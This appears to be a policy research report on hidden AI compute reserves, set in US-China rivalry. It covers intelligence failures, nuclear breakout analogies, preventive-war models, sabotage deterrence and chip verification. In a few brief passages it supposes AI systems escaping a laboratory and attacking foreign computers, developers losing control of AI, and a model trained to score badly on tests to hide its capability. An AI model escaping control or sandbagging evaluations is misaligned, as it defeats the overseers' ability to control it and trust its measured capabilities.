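| June 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |

All three of the agencies' forecasts from 1960 were too high. According to a memorandum from early September 1961 in the State Department records, this was because analysts had assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first ICBM. By then they believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. In 1949 the analysts had underestimated what the Soviet Union could do, but in 1960 they overestimated how much of its capacity it was using. Someone who counts China's chips and assumes that China is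 using a large share of them for one secret model could repeat the 1960 error.

U-2 aircraft and Corona satellites provided better evidence by photographing Soviet territory. Bird and Bird write that the real gap favoured the United States. By the time this evidence arrived, Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. According to a popular history by Gresham, Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and missiles, pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, about ten times the number the US eventually built. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the false belief by exaggerating his missile strength. This made his country look stronger for a few years but also gave the United States a reason to arm faster.

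### Iraq before 1991 and 2003

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of its methods used large electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the 1940s and few analysts were looking for. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Experts disagreed about how close Iraq had come to a bomb, but it was closer than most governments had thought. The coalition went to war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and inspectors dismantled much of the nuclear programme afterwards.

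This failure influenced the next estimate. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Part of the evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no convincing case that the programme had restarted. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and many analysts took that as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

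Fear of a hidden Iraqi weapons programme contributed to a war in 2003, although the United States had not gone to war in 1949 when it confirmed that the Soviet Union had the bomb. An obvious difference is that Iraq was weak, while the Soviet Union could have overrun much of Europe. China, which has nuclear weapons and a large economy, is much more like the Soviet Union in this respect. American leaders in 2003 were also reacting to the attacks of September 2001, so it is impossible to say how much the intelligence error mattered by itself.

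Three famous cases can't show how often such estimates are wrong, or whether they are more often too high or too low. People remember them because the analysts failed, while correct estimates attract little attention. All three concern American intelligence about weapons rather than commercial technology. Gavin (2019) writes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historians accept uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want direct lessons. The cases do show that analysts can err in both directions, even about the same country within twelve years.

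### Nuclear breakout and AI

Breakout time is how long a state would need to turn its stock of enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Analysts commonly assume 25 kilograms enriched to about 90%. Then

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ work the centrifuges can do per month

They measure the work in separative work units (SWU). The table gives approximate figures for a plant that can do 10,000 SWU a year.

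| Starting material | Work still needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,800 SWU | 6 months |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 960 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 56 SWU | 2 days |

A large stock of uranium enriched to 60% is a kind of overhang, because about 99% of the enrichment work is already done. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, of at least a year. It had fallen to a few weeks or less by the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the bomb.

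A similar calculation for AI is

time to a frontier model = installation time + (compute needed ÷ compute available per month)

The earlier upper estimate for an OpenAI training run was 340,000 H100e for three months, or about a million H100e-months. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong could do that much work in 1.7 months if they worked together efficiently. Installation would add three to six months, for a total of about five to eight months.

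But the compute used to train a frontier model grows over time, while a bomb needs roughly the same amount of uranium. If leading developers used five times as much compute a year later, the same chips would have to train for 8.5 months to match them. If Chinese methods became three times as efficient, those chips could train the original model in just over two weeks.

There is also no agreed level of capability at which an AI model becomes decisive, so officials can't say what level a rival would have to reach to break out. Missile analysts had a milder version of this problem, since they could at least count missiles of a known type. *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), an American intelligence estimate, arbitrarily defined a first ICBM capability as 10 missiles and a substantial one as 500.

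The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker still because trained models can be copied. Each bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer can run many copies of a model after training it once, and a thief who takes the weights can skip the training run.

Finally, a stock of chips reveals much less about a government's intentions than a stock of highly enriched uranium does. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, so a large stock at 60% is suspicious in itself. The chips that could train a frontier model also serve ordinary customers, so a country would have good commercial reasons to own them even if it didn't plan to overtake anyone.

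## Strategic models: when a hidden reserve invites or deters attack

A country with a large stock of chips can promise to use them only for ordinary business, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is one of their main explanations for preventive war. Their models also help show when a hidden reserve makes an attack more tempting and when it makes one pointless.

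### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons states may fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a settlement would suit both, but at least one would later gain by breaking it.

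Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Fearon's model to show how a shift in power creates this problem. Two states repeatedly divide something valuable, and either can start a war for all of it. War destroys a fraction d of the value, and the weaker state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the stronger one attacks before the shift when

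Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only 40% after the follower draws on a reserve, and war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. By fighting now, the leader can expect 56% of the original value (0.7 × 0.8). After the shift, the follower could expect 48% from a war (0.6 × 0.8) and would accept no less in a settlement, so the leader could keep at most 52% and does better by attacking now. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave the leader 65% and the follower 35%, since the follower can expect only 24% from fighting today (0.3 × 0.8). But the leader knows that the follower will demand more once it is stronger.

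If war destroyed 30% of the value instead, the leader could expect 49% from fighting now and keep up to 58% by waiting, so it wouldn't attack. If war destroys half or more of the value, the condition for attack can never hold, because a probability can't rise by more than 1. In this model, a leader who expects nuclear retaliation on that scale has no reason to attack, however large the follower's reserve. The model covers only all-out war, so it's a poor guide to covert sabotage, which destroys much less.

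A state that rises slowly can make large concessions while it is still weak. An overhang leaves less time for such concessions, because the chips or methods are already in place.

The rising state may already be ahead. If American laboratories are close to automating their research, Chinese leaders have reason to doubt any promise about how the United States would use the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes, particularly commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

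Private information can also lead to war in the opposite way, by making a rival too confident. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work. A state with a secret AI model would have a similar problem. It could prove its strength by demonstrating an attack on the rival's computers, but the rival would then repair the flaw it had used.

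### When the leader can't see the investment

In Fearon's model, both states know the shift is coming. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the state expects to be attacked before it finishes, so it doesn't invest and there is peace. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to hide it until the shift in power is complete. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state hasn't invested.

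An AI overhang fits the hidden version better than a chip factory does. A factory takes years to build and is hard to hide, but a government could move existing chips from customers to a secret project without buying anything. The threat of war that keeps the peace in the transparent case is also weaker for AI, because a state can hardly threaten war over every large purchase of commercial chips.

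*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) contains an early version of the model. In each period, the leader either attacks or offers the follower a division of whatever they are disputing. If there is no war, the follower can work on a nuclear weapon, which it must develop in two stages, with progress depending partly on luck. The leader sometimes learns which stage the follower has reached and otherwise learns nothing.

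Without an agreement that rewards restraint, the follower always invests. The leader may tolerate the programme throughout. If it wouldn't tolerate a programme in the second stage, it waits to attack until it learns that the follower has reached that stage, or until its suspicion grows too strong.

Suspicion grows even without news. Suppose the follower has a 30% chance of completing the first stage each year. The first two columns of estimates below apply Coe's formula to a hard and an easy second stage. The last column drops Coe's assumption that the leader always knows when the follower has a finished weapon.

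| Years without news | Past stage one, if stage two is hard (10% a year) | Past stage one, if stage two is easy (50% a year) | Past stage one, if success can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% | 66% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% | 83% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% | 97% |

When the second stage is easy, the leader's estimate levels off at about 43%. A follower that had completed the first stage would probably have finished the weapon by now, so the lack of a weapon is reassuring. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a developer can finish an AI model and keep it private. Allowing for this secrecy raises the leader's estimate at five years from 38% to 83%. A leader prepared to attack at 75% would then attack without any new evidence about the follower.

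In the model, a crisis can end when the leader learns the programme is still in the first stage. A new Chinese AI model that is no better than the trend, as Kimi K3 seems to have been, might have a similar effect. But it would reassure American officials only if they believed it was the best model China had.

Coe also solved the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions. Better intelligence greatly reduced the chance of a mistaken war, meaning an attack on a programme still in the first stage. But it usually made war more likely overall, because the leader caught more programmes in the second stage. Where intelligence was initially very poor, an improvement large enough to make the leader wait longer could instead allow more followers to succeed. Similarly, a slower first stage made the leader feel less urgency and raised the follower's chance of eventually getting the weapon.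 Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the policies that Bas and Coe say could backfire.

These results don't transfer easily to the United States and China. Coe assumed that each side loses 1 to 5% of the value at stake in a war, which might suit an American war against a much weaker country. In his model, an attack can be worthwhile only if the follower's weapon would reduce the leader's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. If each side expected to lose a quarter of the value, no shift in the range he studied would be large enough. In the model, winning the war also ends the follower's programme for good, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay an AI project.

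*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty can also prevent war. Its model drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. Instead, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict. This finding is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result because the two models concern different kinds of ignorance. A leader who doesn't know how far a visible trend will go can wait and update the estimate, but one who suspects a secret project may expect no useful news before it is too late. Past capabilities are also a poor guide to a reserve that the rival has never used.

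### When to act

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A state should act if

p × L × e > C

where p is the chance of a dangerous jump by the rival, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that expected loss the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The numbers below are only illustrations, with L at 100 and C at 20.

| Chance of a jump (p) | Effectiveness (e) | Expected loss prevented | Act? |
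|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | No |

Evidence of a hidden reserve might move an official from the first row to the second. If the official then realises that most of the reserve is out of reach, the third row applies. Acting makes sense once p exceeds 22% if effectiveness is 0.9, but p would have to exceed 67% if effectiveness is 0.3.

Greater uncertainty can raise p even if the best estimate of the lead stays the same. In the earlier calculation of the effective-compute lead, partly correlated errors raised the chance that the rival was already ahead from 5% to 12%. With L at 200 and e at 0.9, that increase raises the expected loss prevented from 9 to about 22, just enough to change the answer.

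An attack can be less effective than the share of chips it destroys suggests. If an attack destroyed 80% of the roughly 2 million H100e in China, about 400,000 would remain, as many as the upper estimate for one of OpenAI's final training runs. The surviving chips would be scattered and might lack electricity, so the delay could still be long. But an attack can't destroy a method that the rival's researchers already know, and the attacker would have to find every copy of a finished model's weights to eliminate the model.

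Timing complicates the rule, because a leader that expects a rival to disperse its chips has a reason to attack first. Suppose p is 0.5 and the rival's chips are still concentrated, so e is 0.9, but the leader expects the rival to disperse them within six months, which would reduce e to 0.3. Attacking now yields a net benefit of 25 (45 minus 20), while attacking after the dispersal would yield a net loss. Trying to hide a reserve can therefore provoke an attack, even though a reserve that is already well hidden can deter one. The rival might want the leader to know that some of its capacity is out of reach, without revealing how much it could do with that capacity.

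The answer also depends on how large officials think the loss would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI automates AI research, and that the leader could then easily neutralise every other country's defences. An official who believes this might set L at 1,000. Even with a 10% chance of a jump and an effectiveness of 0.3, the expected benefit of acting would then be 30, which exceeds the cost of 20. But the official should also count the risk of nuclear war. A 5% chance of causing a war with a loss of 1,000 would add 50 to the cost.

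*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, examines what creates pressure for preventive military action. Clark (2025), writing about the paper in *Import AI 430*, takes it to mean that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining AI's potential to leaders might increase the danger, but keeping them ignorant hardly seems a good alternative.

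### Attack, sabotage, export controls and racing

A state can respond to a suspected reserve in ways other than preventive action, and some responses depend more than others on finding the reserve. The next table uses invented values for C and e, with L at 100, to show how likely a jump might have to be to justify each response.

| Response | C | Needed p if the response reaches all capacity | Needed p if much capacity is hidden |
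|---|---|---|---|
| Military attack on data centres | 60 | 86% (e = 0.7) | Never worthwhile (e = 0.3) |
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 33% (e = 0.3) | 100% (e = 0.1) |
| Tighter export controls | 2 | 20% (e = 0.1) | 40% (e = 0.05) |
| Faster development at home | 5 | 17% (e = 0.3) | 17% (e = 0.3) |

Export controls do little about chips that a rival already has, but they can slow the growth of its stock, and their downsides are small enough that they're worth trying on weaker evidence. A government can speed up its own development without knowing where the rival's reserve is. The United States also has the larger overhang to draw on. This may be partly why American leaders responded to the Soviet bomb and the supposed missile gap by building more weapons.

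The table leaves out the rival's response to racing. If the leader moves half its chips into one project, the follower has more reason to do the same or to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could lead to war, leave the United States behind, or cause developers to neglect safety and lose control of their AI. If so, racing does much more harm than the table's figure of 5.

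### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it could. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeds, and this expectation deters states from trying.

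"Superintelligence Strategy" describes several levels of escalation. A state first spies on the project. Insiders or hackers then secretly tamper with the training data or the model so that the model performs poorly. If that isn't enough, the state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then perhaps physically attack the building. In the worst case, it can threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

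Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is very difficult. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cyber sabotage is also hard to recognise, because training runs often give unpredictable results. They expect spying to be easy too, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

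If they are right about spying, a rival would have trouble keeping a reserve hidden. Spies reading company messages might learn of a secret method or model that satellites can't detect. Their argument is strongest for a large project on one site, such as the government-led compound in the desert that they warn against, and weaker for finished models, which could run on small groups of chips in ordinary data centres. The saboteur may also be unsure whether the sabotage worked, because a disappointing public model could mean either that it did or that the rival has kept a better one back.

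To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear what would provoke each level of response and build large data centres away from cities. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, partly through inspections. An overhang makes this distinction difficult because the same chips can be used for both.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney disagree in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay in support of one objection, that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A threat to bomb data centres may therefore not be credible, so deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on covert methods.

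*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for any course that AI takes, rather than aim to win the race or slow it down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. Their measures include making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Resilience lowers L in the rule, and it works without finding the rival's reserve. If it reduced L from 100 to 40, attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 18 in the second row of the first decision table, less than the cost of 20.

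### Obstacles to a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the RAND paper that Clark discussed, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language site's repost of a RAND summary, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

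Rendall and colleagues see several obstacles to an attack. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. The most serious obstacle is the risk of nuclear war, but they don't consider it decisive, because the United States accepted that risk during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a state could plainly see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

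That condition matters for overhangs because a hidden reserve gives the leader a reason to worry but not the clear evidence that might persuade it to risk nuclear war. The danger may be greatest when a secret project is partly discovered, since the leader then has good evidence of a threat and perhaps little time to respond.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they had a good chance of winning. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, since a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems. A clash over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could then become a war even if neither side had planned a preventive attack.

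Researchers disagree about which period is the most dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with RAND, considers whether the greater risk comes from the ambiguous time before AGI or from the race itself. Hidden reserves connect the two risks, because not knowing what a rival has gives each side a reason to race.

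### Tests of the models

Bas and Coe compared their model with the history of nuclear programmes. They report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most confrontations between a would-be nuclear state and a potential attacker developed. This gives some support to the idea that beliefs about a rival's progress affect decisions to attack. But nearly all the states that might have been attacked were much weaker than China is now.

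A war game or survey experiment could test the effect of uncertainty more directly, but no published one seems to vary how certain participants are about a rival's AI progress while keeping the central estimate the same. A useful design would tell everyone that the rival is estimated to be eight months behind. Half would learn that the true figure is almost certainly between six and ten months, and the other half that it could be anywhere from zero to 17. Within each half, some would hear that an attack had a 90% chance of stopping the rival's project, and others a 30% chance. Participants would then choose between attack, sabotage, export controls, faster development and waiting.

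If the decision rule describes how people think, the wider range should increase support for attack mainly among those who believe an attack would work. Others should prefer faster development or waiting. Experienced officials would be better participants than the general public, though even they might take risks in a game that they would avoid with a real nuclear-armed opponent.

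## Verification: which uncertainties inspection can reduce

An inspector can count chips and sometimes check what they are used for. Unreleased models are much harder to inspect, and unpublished methods harder still. In the earlier illustration, the leader was 8.4 months ahead, give or take 8.5. If inspectors established exactly how many chips each country had and what share it used for frontier work, the margin of error would shrink to 5.7 months, and the chance that the supposed follower was already ahead would fall from about 5% to under 1%. Most of the improvement would come from knowing how the countries use their chips, so inspectors would need to do more than count them.

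### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could start with production records, because few companies make the essential parts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. But records kept outside China wouldn't cover chips assembled inside it, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its own factories.

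A registry lists who owns each chip and where it should be, but someone has to check these records. One way to check location is for a trusted server to send the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes software versions of this check as near-term and versions built into the chip as still needing research. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is being used for.

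Inspectors can also visit a site or look at it by video. A newer idea, from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips chosen at random. A buyer who has resold those chips can't comply. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance is 26%.

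To learn what chips are doing, inspectors need continuous access. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the chips off and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

### Chips that prove how they are used

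Hardware-enabled guarantees are chip features that prove or limit how someone uses a chip, and they could reduce the need for resident inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, put a separate security processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The countries agree on a design. They can adapt an existing one, develop a new one together, or fit two security processors, one from each side, so that the device locks if their outputs differ.
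2. Representatives of each side watch production, and someone other than the manufacturer tests every security processor.
3. An international body registers the relevant factories, chips and data centres, including AI chips without the feature.
4. The devices travel in sealed packaging, and each customer gets a random selection, so nobody can arrange to buy a doctored batch.
5. National intelligence agencies search for secret factories and data centres and report what they find.

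As a further check, examiners would take about one finished device in every thousand for detailed testing. The chance that this sample includes at least one of n doctored devices is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that at least one doctored device is examined is 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000 and 95% if there are 3,000. A secret training project that needed tens of thousands of doctored chips would therefore be very likely to have at least one examined, though the examiners would still have to recognise the tampering. The scheme gives less protection against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

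According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the mechanisms that treaty verification most needs were still in research and development in April 2026. These include on-chip meters, proofs of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches. The more feasible mechanisms mostly help with monitoring and administration. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of their scheme could expand fairly quickly, but that high assurance would take longer.

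### Chips made before the scheme began

The roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 don't have these features. If total computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, those chips will make up only about 6% of the world's stock after three years. But they will still work, and better methods will let them do more. China may also depend on older chips for longer, because export controls limit its access to new ones.

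Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first at detecting hidden capacity. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. A state that had smuggled or diverted chips before an agreement could leave them out of its declaration.

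Larger computing sites are easier to find. In one test of satellite detection, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. But Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

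The next table shows how long such a site would take to match the upper estimate for one of OpenAI's 2025 training runs, about a million H100e running for a month.

| Hidden site | With current methods | Methods 3 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 8.5 years | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 10 months | 3.4 months | 1 month |

With current methods, the smaller site is of little use for frontier training. If methods improve tenfold a year, by late 2027 it could match the 2025 run in under a year, although the frontier will have advanced by then. It could run a finished model much sooner, and 1,250 copies, each using eight chips, might be enough for a cyber operation.

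### Outside evaluators and unreleased models

Satellites cannot detect a finished model, so outsiders need access to the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He considers this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent audits and board oversight, and that the White House was considering making it binding.

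At the end of November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that five principles be put into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a managed pace for the most capable models. Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for models on sale. The reporting deadline makes a large difference because a regulator would learn of a release gap only after it had closed if reports were due at release, but while it still existed if they were due when staff began using a model.

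The speed limit would be a waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before outsiders heard of the model. A 60-day wait would have lasted until 25 April, so rivals would have known about the model before it could help build the next one.

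Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was keeping to the wait. They could not tell from a data centre's power consumption whether researchers were using a model to write code. Evaluators inside the company could read its usage records, but they would have to decide whether a model's help in building an ordinary software tool counts as help with the next model.

A foreign government would learn much less than a domestic regulator, which could demand the model and the records, question staff and punish false answers. A Chinese official would probably get only the published report, which might contain very little, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic suggests. The official would also have to trust evaluators working under American law. Even an honest report on one company wouldn't show whether another developer, or an intelligence agency, had something better. American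 officials would face the same problems with a report on a Chinese developer.

The two governments could learn more by agreeing on a set of tests, having a joint team run them on the developer's premises, and sharing only the scores. A high score would show that the model was capable, but a low score would be weaker evidence that the developer lacked a capable model, because it could have presented an older model or trained the new one to do badly.

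### Methods and large experiments

A better training method may fit in a few pages of text or exist only in a few researchers' memories. A government can't prove that it has no such method, and can hardly prove that it has one without revealing it. Inspectors who searched a laboratory's computers would have to read its most valuable secrets to know whether they had found anything.

Most proposals therefore restrict large training runs rather than ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Running at a third of their peak speed, about 1,100 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month, while 10^27 would require 1.1 million. A limit of 10^27 would be fairly easy to police, because a run that large needs a very large site or a very long time. But a hidden site with the computing power of 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit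 in five weeks.

Monitoring large runs would detect some research. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a developer will usually want to test a new method at large scale before relying on it. An inspector would see that the test had taken place and how much compute it used, but not what the researchers learned. If a developer ran a long series of large tests without producing a new model, inspectors would have reason to ask questions.

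But important discoveries may need very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage in experiments with older-style models that each took less than 10^17 operations to train, about five minutes on one H100. No practical limit would cover work on that scale. Two of the eight proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, which might reveal that a group of leading scientists had moved to a secret project.

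If inspectors verify how much compute went into a model that outsiders can test, analysts can also work out how efficient the developer's methods were. That would reduce the largest remaining error in the estimated lead, but only for methods already used in such a model.

### What disclosure could cost

A complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Under the earlier decision rule, a register that raised an attack's effectiveness from 30% to 90% could make the attack worthwhile, unless the attacker also concluded from it that a dangerous jump was unlikely. A state with a real reserve would therefore have good reason to refuse such a register.

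Disclosure can also help a rival catch up, which is why Anthropic removed details from METR's report. It can expose weakness too, and Khrushchev would have lost much of the benefit of his boasts if inspectors had counted his missiles in 1960. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials valued talks with Beijing because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to say very little.

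Despite these objections, governments can prevent a false alarm without revealing everything. A state could deposit a sealed list of its sites and open only the entries that inspectors pick at random. Inspectors could report that a site had fewer than a certain number of chips, or that it wasn't running a large training job, without copying any code. Aarne and Petrie's paired security processors are based on similar reasoning, since neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

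An inspection that finds nothing should reassure officials only to the extent that it was likely to find a hidden project if one existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 12% chance that a rival is ahead because of a hidden project. If inspectors had an 80% chance of finding the project and found nothing, the official's estimate should fall to about 3%. If they had only a 20% chance, it should fall to about 10%, and the official has learned very little. Limited inspection is therefore most useful against fears of very large secret projects, which inspectors are more likely to find. This would be valuable because those projects are the most likely to overturn a lead. However, nobody has shown how the United States and China would inspect each other, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem out of their analysis.

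### American and Chinese steps in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. By 21 September they had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Lim and Kok described mistrust as an obstacle.

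Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments did announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese statement used "AI".

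In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to sharing information about unreleased models. But they could exchange test methods without sharing results, and neither has publicly offered to declare its chips or admit inspectors.

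The incident channel could prevent one kind of false alarm. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked foreign computers, the laboratory's home government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A sudden jump in capability might not count as an incident.

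When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the other could check this. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American restrictions on AI chips would test the improved relations. The restrictions give Chinese companies another reason to hide where their chips are, which would make any later declaration harder to verify.
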